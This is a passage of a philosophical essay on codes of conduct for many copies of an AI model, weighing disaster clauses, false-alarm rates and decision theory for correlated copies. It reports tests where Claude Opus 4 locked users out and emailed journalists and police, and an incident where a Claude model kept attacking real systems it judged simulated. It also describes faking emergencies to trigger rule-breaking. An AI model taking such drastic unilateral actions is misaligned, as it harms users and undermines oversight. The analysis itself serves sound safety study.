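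A 1 percent chance that all the copies err together is reassuring for secrets but worrying for bank accounts, where a few mistaken freezes do little harm but a great many could cause a panic. The table also assumes that the copies all have the same evidence. If they receive different reports, their mistakes may be nearly independent, and the chance that at least one of them publishes the secret rises again. Someone can also raise the risk by repeatedly rewording a false emergency. If 100 versions each have an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 63 percent.

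Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to discourage agents from acting solely on their own judgment. Agreement among copies would be a poor test of that judgment, since copies with the same evidence tend to agree whether they are right or wrong. They would have to check with people or with a model that makes different errors.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has often been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a reason not to forbid all independent action. It supports a disaster clause for copies less strongly, because the historical cases involve people, who had different information and could often be resisted by others.

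### How well models judge emergencies

Much of the relevant evidence comes from tests of whether models will report wrongdoing without being told to. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests that gave the model computer tools, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and instructions to take initiative. The model often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that the model could take such steps by mistake if its information was incomplete or misleading.

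*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) reports similar tests on models from several companies. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Models reported wrongdoing substantially more often when told to act morally, and less often when given a more complicated task, or more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. None of these changes affects how serious the wrongdoing is, so a model's willingness to act in an emergency seems to depend partly on factors that should be irrelevant.

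The experiments by Libert and colleagues suggest the same, since in the most extreme case rewording a situation reversed nearly every decision. A disaster clause would not work reliably if copies applied it to one description of an industrial leak but not to another.

Models can also be wrong about whether a situation is real. In one incident that Khursheed and colleagues discuss, a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated. The same mistake could undermine a disaster clause by leading a copy to do nothing in a real emergency, or to break rules too readily because it thinks its actions have no real effects.

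Tests with staged wrongdoing mainly measure how often a model acts when it encounters wrongdoing. An evaluator also needs the rate of false alarms in ordinary work, which is much harder to measure because it has to be so low. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the evaluator would need about 300,000 independent harmless cases with no false alarms, and rewordings of the same case would not count as independent. Many of the cases should look alarming at first, such as a novelist's questions about poison or a fire drill.

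### Four designs for a code

A developer could give copies the full disaster clause, which lets them break any rule when they believe the stakes are high enough, or could set a very high threshold for using that clause. A limited clause would let copies refuse a task or alert a responsible person even when another rule forbids it, but would not let them break rules in any other way. The developer could also have no disaster clause at all.

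The table compares these designs over a billion decisions with ten real disasters. As before, averting a disaster is worth 5,000 units. With the limited clause, copies recognize nine disasters, and people respond in time to six of the alerts. Each of the 10,000 false alerts uses 1 unit of somebody's time. With the high threshold, copies recognize five disasters but raise a false alarm once in 10 million decisions, or 100 times in all. The table leaves out the small harm from justified breaches and correct alerts.

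| Design | Disasters averted | Net value if a needless breach does 1 unit of harm | Net value if it does 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clause | 9 | 35,000 | −955,000 |
| Refuse or alert only | 6 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| High threshold | 5 | 24,900 | 15,000 |
| No clause | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full clause is best for minor rules if the false alarms are scattered. But if all 10,000 came at once and the harm grew as in the bank example, the clause's net value would fall from 35,000 to −65,000. Simultaneous false alerts are much less dangerous. If 10,000 copies report the same false emergency, one person can investigate it and dismiss all the reports, as long as the system groups them so that people don't miss a report of something else.

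The high threshold protects against ordinary mistakes but not against deception, because someone who knows that copies respond only to extreme emergencies will invent one. A single message that convinced 10,000 copies at once could do 110,000 units of harm even when only a minor rule was at stake. That is more than four times the 25,000 units the copies gain by averting five disasters. The threshold is also hard to verify, because an evaluator would need about 30 million harmless test cases to show that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10 million.

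The blog post *Ethical Injunctions* defends leaving out the clause. It describes an injunction as a rule that "guards you from your own cleverness". Its example is self-deception. A person may hold a few comforting false beliefs without harm, then suffer an unforeseen loss that outweighs all the benefits. The false-alarm calculation supports a similar rule for copies. If more than 99.9 percent of a model's apparent reasons for breaking a rule in an emergency are mistaken, then a copy that finds such a reason persuasive is most likely mistaken too.

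A code without the clause would still let copies prevent harm in many situations. On Woodard's account, the reason to prevent harm remains even when no rule makes it override other reasons, so a copy could warn a user about a gas leak as long as nothing in the code forbade it. In the case of the murderer at the door, a copy could decline to answer without lying. But a customer's instruction to keep a matter confidential might stop a copy from telling anyone that people were about to die, unless the code included the limited clause.

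For most work, the limited clause is the best of the four. It gives up some benefit on minor rules but cannot produce the enormous losses of the full clause. For serious rules, it is better than the high threshold only if people respond in time to more than five of the nine alerts, and better than no clause if they respond in time to more than two. A company that adopts it should therefore make sure someone is always available to receive alerts.

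The words "refuse" and "alert" also need to be defined. A copy that is steering a ship or regulating a patient's oxygen could cause a disaster by stopping, so refusal should mean declining a new task or handing over control safely. An alert to the press or the police may break a confidence and damage an innocent person's reputation, so alerts should normally go to someone the company has named in advance, with a separate rule for when someone's life is in immediate danger.

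The limited clause, which lets a copy only refuse or alert someone, fails when no one can be reached. Suppose a copy operates the gates of a dam and must keep them closed until an engineer approves opening them. The water is rising, the telephone lines are down, and the dam will burst within an hour unless the gates are opened. A copy that follows the clause will let the dam burst, and a critic could fairly call this rule worship.

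Developers can handle many such cases with specific emergency rules, and copies can learn far more of these than people can. The dam's operator might tell the copy to open one gate if two separate gauges show the water above a marked level and no engineer has replied for ten minutes. The copy then breaks no rule and does not have to decide whether the situation is a disaster. The gate will sometimes open because both gauges have failed, but engineers can estimate how often that will happen and compare the damage with that of a burst dam.

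## Checking whose choice the evaluation guides

Whatever method they use to set an acceptance rate, rule consequentialists consider how a whole population would behave and use the result to guide one agent. Podgorski argues that this step is the real fault in rule consequentialism, however realistic the rate. No individual can bring about a world in which 90 percent of people accept a code, or one in which everyone does. However, an AI developer decides what disposition it tries to give millions of copies, so the objection may apply to a copy but not to its developer.

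### Utility landmines

Podgorski presents the objection using imaginary devices called utility landmines, which do nothing until some exact condition holds, such as a certain percentage of people accepting a certain rule. A goodmine then produces good things forever, while a badmine produces misery and destroys the universe. These devices exaggerate a feature of ordinary rules, whose effects can also depend on how many people accept them. Pacifism, for example, would have some great benefits only if everyone were a pacifist. The rule "if you play an instrument, play the oboe" does serious harm to music only when nearly everyone follows it.

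Podgorski also imagines a factory that makes duds, which are landmines that a given agent can do nothing to set off. Any plausible moral theory, Podgorski proposes, should meet three constraints:

1. An agent must not set off a badmine if they can avoid it without doing something even worse.
2. An agent must set off a goodmine if they can do so without a comparably serious moral cost.
3. What an agent ought to do does not generally depend on which duds exist.

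Suppose 30 percent of people accept a rule to do a jumping jack every day at noon. A goodmine goes off if exactly 90 percent accept the rule, and a badmine goes off if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while acceptance is at any other level. Hooker evaluates rules only at 90 percent acceptance, where this one has wonderful results, so the ideal code contains it. Anyone who obeys the rule today sets off the badmine and destroys the universe, which violates the first constraint.

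If we replace the badmine with a goodmine that goes off only if nobody does a jumping jack today, obeying the rule violates the second constraint. Both cases violate the third constraint, because the goodmine at 90 percent is a dud for every individual but still determines what they all ought to do. A disaster clause doesn't help if the goodmine requires people to accept the jumping jack rule without exceptions.

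Other ways of setting the rate fail for similar reasons:

- **Smith's optimum rate:** A goodmine at 100 percent acceptance gives the rule a higher peak than any rival, whatever the rule does at the actual level.
- **Ridge's average:** A goodmine that goes off at every level above 80 percent outweighs any harm at the actual level.
- **Parfit's test, which selects the rules that do best at every level:** Goodmines can reward incompatible rules at different levels, so that no set of rules is best at all of them.

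Podgorski doesn't discuss Tobia's probability-weighted score, but the objection seems to apply when an individual uses the score. The probabilities describe how many people would accept a code if a society adopted it, and an individual cannot make a society adopt one.

A rule consequentialist might respond by having the test count the results of complying with a code in exactly the agent's circumstances, but then the best code will always agree with act consequentialism. Suppose code S tells the agent to do something less good than the best available act. A code that is identical to S except that it requires the best act in those circumstances does better there and equally well everywhere else, so S wasn't the best code. Rule consequentialism therefore loses its distinctive verdicts about promises and theft.

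Podgorski argues that landmines are not too strange to matter, because they are improbable but still possible, and milder versions, like the benefits of universal pacifism, are common.

### The developer's choice

Podgorski does allow us to use theories to compare distant worlds when we are judging something larger than an individual act. John Rawls, for example, assessed whether a society's institutions were just. Podgorski suggests that we can use a theory to assess an institution or a collective pattern of behavior in this way if we don't infer that individuals may simply act accordingly. The application to AI that follows is an inference from this remark.

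For a developer choosing what to train, a world in which every copy accepts a rule is not distant, because it differs from the actual world only by one decision and whatever luck training involves. If a goodmine went off when every copy accepted the rule, the developer would have an excellent reason to train the model on that rule.

A goodmine that went off only when exactly 90 percent of the model's copies accepted the rule would never go off, because the copies either all accept it or all reject it. Hooker's fixed rate would still count the goodmine's full benefit in the rule's favor, while Tobia's weighted score would count none of it, since 90 percent acceptance has a probability of zero. To satisfy the third constraint, the developer therefore has to treat the acceptance rate as a forecast of what the training will produce.

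Judging a code then means judging a single act of training by its expected consequences, as an act consequentialist would. This doesn't mean the copies should be act consequentialists themselves. In *Solving the ideal worlds problem* (2021), Perl discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a sheriff who can stop a mob from hanging five people by framing one innocent person. Framing someone secretly may do more good than harm, because a single sheriff cannot destroy the public's trust in the courts. Rule consequentialists condemn it because that trust would collapse if sheriffs generally did it.

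A developer whose model prepared evidence for courts all over a country could destroy that trust on its own. The developer would have to count this loss as an ordinary consequence of the training. Perl concedes that a rule permitting such framing only when the chance of discovery is 2 percent might leave trust among people intact. But if copies of the model did this 1,000 times, about 20 cases would be discovered, and each would be evidence that every other copy was willing to do the same.

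The developer does not control the people and other AI systems that the copies deal with. Suppose a code lets copies pay invoices without checking them, which gains 100 units if 90 percent of suppliers are honest but loses 200 if only 60 percent are. If 60 percent are honest, the developer cannot raise the figure to 90 by training a model, and so is no more able than anyone else to bring about 90 percent honesty. Hooker's 90 percent is therefore a poor assumption even about the people around the copies, unless the evidence supports it.

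The same is true of a code that would work well only if every AI company adopted it. A company evaluating the code should weight that result by the chance that the others will adopt it, including any chance that its own example will persuade them.

### The copy's choice

A single copy cannot retrain the others. Suppose ten copies each control one stretch of a highway, and their code tells them to open both sides to outbound traffic when a city needs to evacuate. People get out much faster if all ten do this. But if only one copy receives the evacuation order and follows the code, cars on its stretch will run into oncoming traffic.

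The developer may still have been right to train the model on this code, if such failures are rare enough. But the copy's act would be terrible, and the good results of all ten copies acting together do not justify it. A developer who foresees the problem can require each copy to confirm that the others have the order before it acts. Podgorski's point is that a code can be the best one to train on and still require a harmful act in a situation nobody foresaw.

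An evaluator comparing codes should consider the copy's perspective as well as the developer's, because a model that can reason about its code may conclude that its own compliance achieves nothing. If one copy finds this argument convincing, other copies in the same position probably will too, and the beneficial pattern of compliance will collapse. A defender of the code could reply that the copy should take this into account, because its choice is evidence of what the others will do.

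### Near-replicas in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) describes a situation that tests this reply. Two prisoners in separate rooms can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each also receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Each therefore gets $1 million if both leave it, but only $1,000 if both take it.

Suppose the prisoners think so alike that each one's choice is evidence of the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the two are equally likely to leave the money and their choices have correlation r, the second is more likely to leave it, by r, when the first leaves it than when the first takes it. A prisoner who leaves the money therefore gives up $1,000 but on average gets r × $1,000,000 more from the other prisoner. By this calculation, leaving it is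 better if r is above 0.001. Lewis expresses the same threshold as a 50.05 percent average reliability in predicting one prisoner's choice from the other's, so evidential decision theory can recommend leaving the money even when the prisoners are poor replicas of each other.

Lewis nevertheless thinks it rational to take the $1,000, however alike the prisoners are. He accepts causal decision theory, on which the rational act is the one that would cause the best outcome. Neither prisoner can affect whether they get the million themselves, so each will be $1,000 richer for taking the $1,000.

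Leslie (1991) disagrees about exact doubles, arguing that if my double is certain to do whatever I do, I can ensure that it throws a stone by throwing one myself. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done. On this view, a copy has power over its exact doubles' behavior in the sense that matters, so Podgorski's objection would not apply to that part of the pattern, though it would on Lewis's view.

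In Lewis's example, copies that care equally about everyone wouldn't need this argument, because each would leave the $1,000 to give the other side $1 million. The disagreement matters when a copy's act does no good unless others act the same way. With the three factories on a river, a copy that burns its waste alone loses 6 units, but if all three copies burn theirs, the result is worth 12.

Under causal decision theory, a copy that expects the others to discharge should discharge too. Now suppose that if this copy discharges, both others certainly do, and that if it burns, both others burn with probability c and otherwise both discharge. Under evidential decision theory, burning has a value of 12c − 6(1 − c) = 18c − 6, so it is better than discharging if c is above one-third. The evidence must be much stronger here than in Lewis's example because the possible gain is smaller relative to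 the sacrifice.

### When copies are imperfect replicas

A copy's choice is strong evidence about the other copies only if they are in much the same situation, like the calls that shared an identifier in the experiments by Ezaki and colleagues. A copy at one factory might learn a lot from its choice about copies with the same readings, but almost nothing about a copy working in a bank.

This limits how much of a code the reply can defend. A rule about confidentiality, for example, is valuable because patients, bank customers and many others can trust all the copies. A copy deciding whether to reveal one patient's secret learns little from its choice about what copies in banks do. So even if evidence counts, the choice provides little evidence about most of the pattern that justifies the rule.

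Knowing the model's disposition in advance also weakens the evidence that a copy's choice gives it about the other copies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that an agent's choice can inform it about similar agents because the agent first learns something about itself. Suppose a copy knows from published tests that its model burns waste 10 percent of the time in this situation, with chance deciding each case independently. Whatever it chooses, the other two copies each still have a 10 percent chance of burning waste.

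Burning would let the copy save the river only if exactly one of the other two burned, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The expected benefit is 0.18 × 30 = 5.4 units, less than the 6 units the copy loses by burning. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, the copy should now discharge, although all three copies would do better if they always burned.

Another reply is that the copies' choices are logically linked. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention theories on which an agent chooses the result of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, rather than a single physical act. This fits a model quite well, because the weights and the input together fix the probability of each output. But a copy with input x would choose only for copies with input x. The weights also fix the output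 probabilities for another input, x′, but reasoning about x need not bear on them.

Cooper and colleagues examine whether causal decision theory can reach the same answer if an agent is unsure which copy it is. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. Someone who thinks they have a 50 percent chance of being a simulation inside the predictor has a causal reason to leave the $1,000, because if they are the simulation, leaving it causes the predictor to fill the box. The expected gain from leaving the $1,000 is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

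The best policy is the one an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Cooper and colleagues prove that causal decision theory permits this policy in a wide range of cases if the agent has suitable beliefs about which copy it is. The proof assumes that other agents' behavior varies smoothly with the agent's policy, and that their actions are independent once their policies are fixed. Copies that act on a shared identifier can violate the second assumption.

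Even where the result holds, it shows only that the best policy is permissible, and worse ones may be permissible too. If all three factory copies are sure to discharge, a copy that is unsure which factory it runs still has no causal reason to burn, because burning would waste 6 units at any of them.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI agents should consider how their actions affect the value of the whole plan, as judged before the game began. For copies of a model, this perspective is close to the developer's. The developer can also train the copies to follow a good plan without settling which decision theory is correct. The evaluator should then test whether a copy keeps to the plan when someone presents Lewis's argument that its choice cannot affect the other copies' choices.

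### Judging rules by what agents actually do

Perl tries to remove distant worlds from rule consequentialism. Under the Patterned View, which Perl proposes in the 2021 paper, a rule's evaluation depends only on the actual good and bad results of acts that the rule classifies as right. A rule requiring fair trials gets credit for the trust that fair trials produce. A rule permitting sheriffs to frame people gets credit for the lives this actually saves, which Perl expects to be a smaller benefit. Duds never do anything, so they cannot affect the evaluation.

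Rules must also be general, which excludes exceptions such as "but I may frame people". Where no cooperative pattern does better than individual judgment, the Patterned View adds a Benefit Rule, which requires agents to choose a greater benefit over a lesser one. This rule applies only to acts that the other rules allow.

The Patterned View is hard to use for choosing a model's code, because the choice determines which results become actual. Suppose training on code A would produce 100 units of good and training on code B would produce 120. If the developer trains on A, only A's results occur, so the view credits only A's rules for what the copies do. Perl discusses a similar worry about a society that will always award jobs through patronage, although awarding them on merit would be better. Perl answers that patronage violates the Benefit Rule. By the same reasoning, the developer should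 choose B, but then the Patterned View gives the same advice as act consequentialism.

The view also has trouble when copies and people do the same kind of work. Suppose people act without asking permission 100 times, gaining 5 units each time, and copies do so 900 times, losing 1 unit each time. A rule that classifies acting without permission as right gets 500 − 900 = −400 units. People would then have to ask permission because copies do badly when they act without it. Separate rules would solve this, but Perl leaves open whether even "human" is a general enough term to appear in a moral rule. A rule that mentioned a relevant ability, such as being able to check the facts, might be acceptable.

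A critic of Perl argues that actual patterns can mislead an agent just as imaginary ones can. In the critic's example, two contestants on a game show can save many lives if both press a green button. All previous contestants have done so, so the rule "press green" is credited with saving many lives. Now one contestant refuses to press green. The other could still save some people by pressing red, but would save nobody by following the rule.

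The Benefit Rule might handle this case, since pressing red does more good. The critic therefore adds a second case, in which two judges must sentence a group of criminals. If both decide carefully, the sentences are just, and if both decide at random, the sentences are moderately unjust. If the judges disagree, an appeals court imposes extremely unjust sentences. One judge announces that they will not decide carefully. The Benefit Rule cannot excuse the other judge from deciding carefully, because the rule requiring fair trials takes priority over it.

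Two copies of one model with the same evidence would rarely have this problem, because they would probably both decide carefully or both fail to. A copy working with a careless person or another company's model could easily have it. Suppose 990 pairs of copies decide carefully and produce 10 units of good each, while 10 mixed pairs, in which only the copy decides carefully, do 50 units of harm each. The careful rule still produces a net 9,900 − 500 = 9,400 units of good, and this total hides the harm in the mixed pairs. An evaluator should therefore examine mixed pairs separately and consider a rule for them, such as requiring the copy to report the problem before any sentence takes effect.

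Perl's later paper, *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, defends views based on actual patterns against a different objection. If a gremlin caused a disaster whenever someone rejected slavery, such views would seem to make slavery right. Perl replies that our certainty that slavery would still be wrong is not evidence against them. Our moral judgments may reflect what communities have learned from long experience, which has never included such gremlins. The certainty could be an illusion, like the bent look of a pencil in a glass of water.

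This defense implies that our intuitions about how copies should behave may also be poor evidence, since human history hasn't included millions of agents with one disposition either. Developers would have to rely more on experiments that compare how different codes work.

### Treating the problem as a conflict of duties

*The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted* (Copp, 2020) defends a version of rule consequentialism that still relies on idealized worlds. Copp regards it as a theory of the nature and point of morality, which might help decide between act consequentialism and its rivals instead of competing with them. On this view, when an ideal rule has bad results in the real world, the case is a conflict between pro tanto duties, which hold unless something outweighs them. For example, a duty not to use violence could be outweighed by a duty to protect a victim.

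For the copy on the highway, the duty to follow the evacuation plan would conflict with the duty not to cause crashes, and the duty not to cause crashes should clearly win. The copy can reach the right answer knowing only that the other nine haven't opened their stretches to outbound traffic. It doesn't need to know what they would do in every possible world.

However, Podgorski raises a difficulty for any view on which ideal rules provide reasons that other reasons can outweigh. If the reasons from ideal rules are too strong, they will still justify terrible acts, and if they are too weak, the rules will hardly matter. Duds could also determine what one should do when the other reasons are nearly equal.

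Weighing duties can also lead to the same false alarms as the disaster clause. A copy that wrongly thinks a duty to prevent harm outweighs a rule will break the rule needlessly. A developer who follows Copp's approach therefore has to decide how much weight each duty gets, and test the model on conflicts where it is easy to misjudge which duty is stronger.
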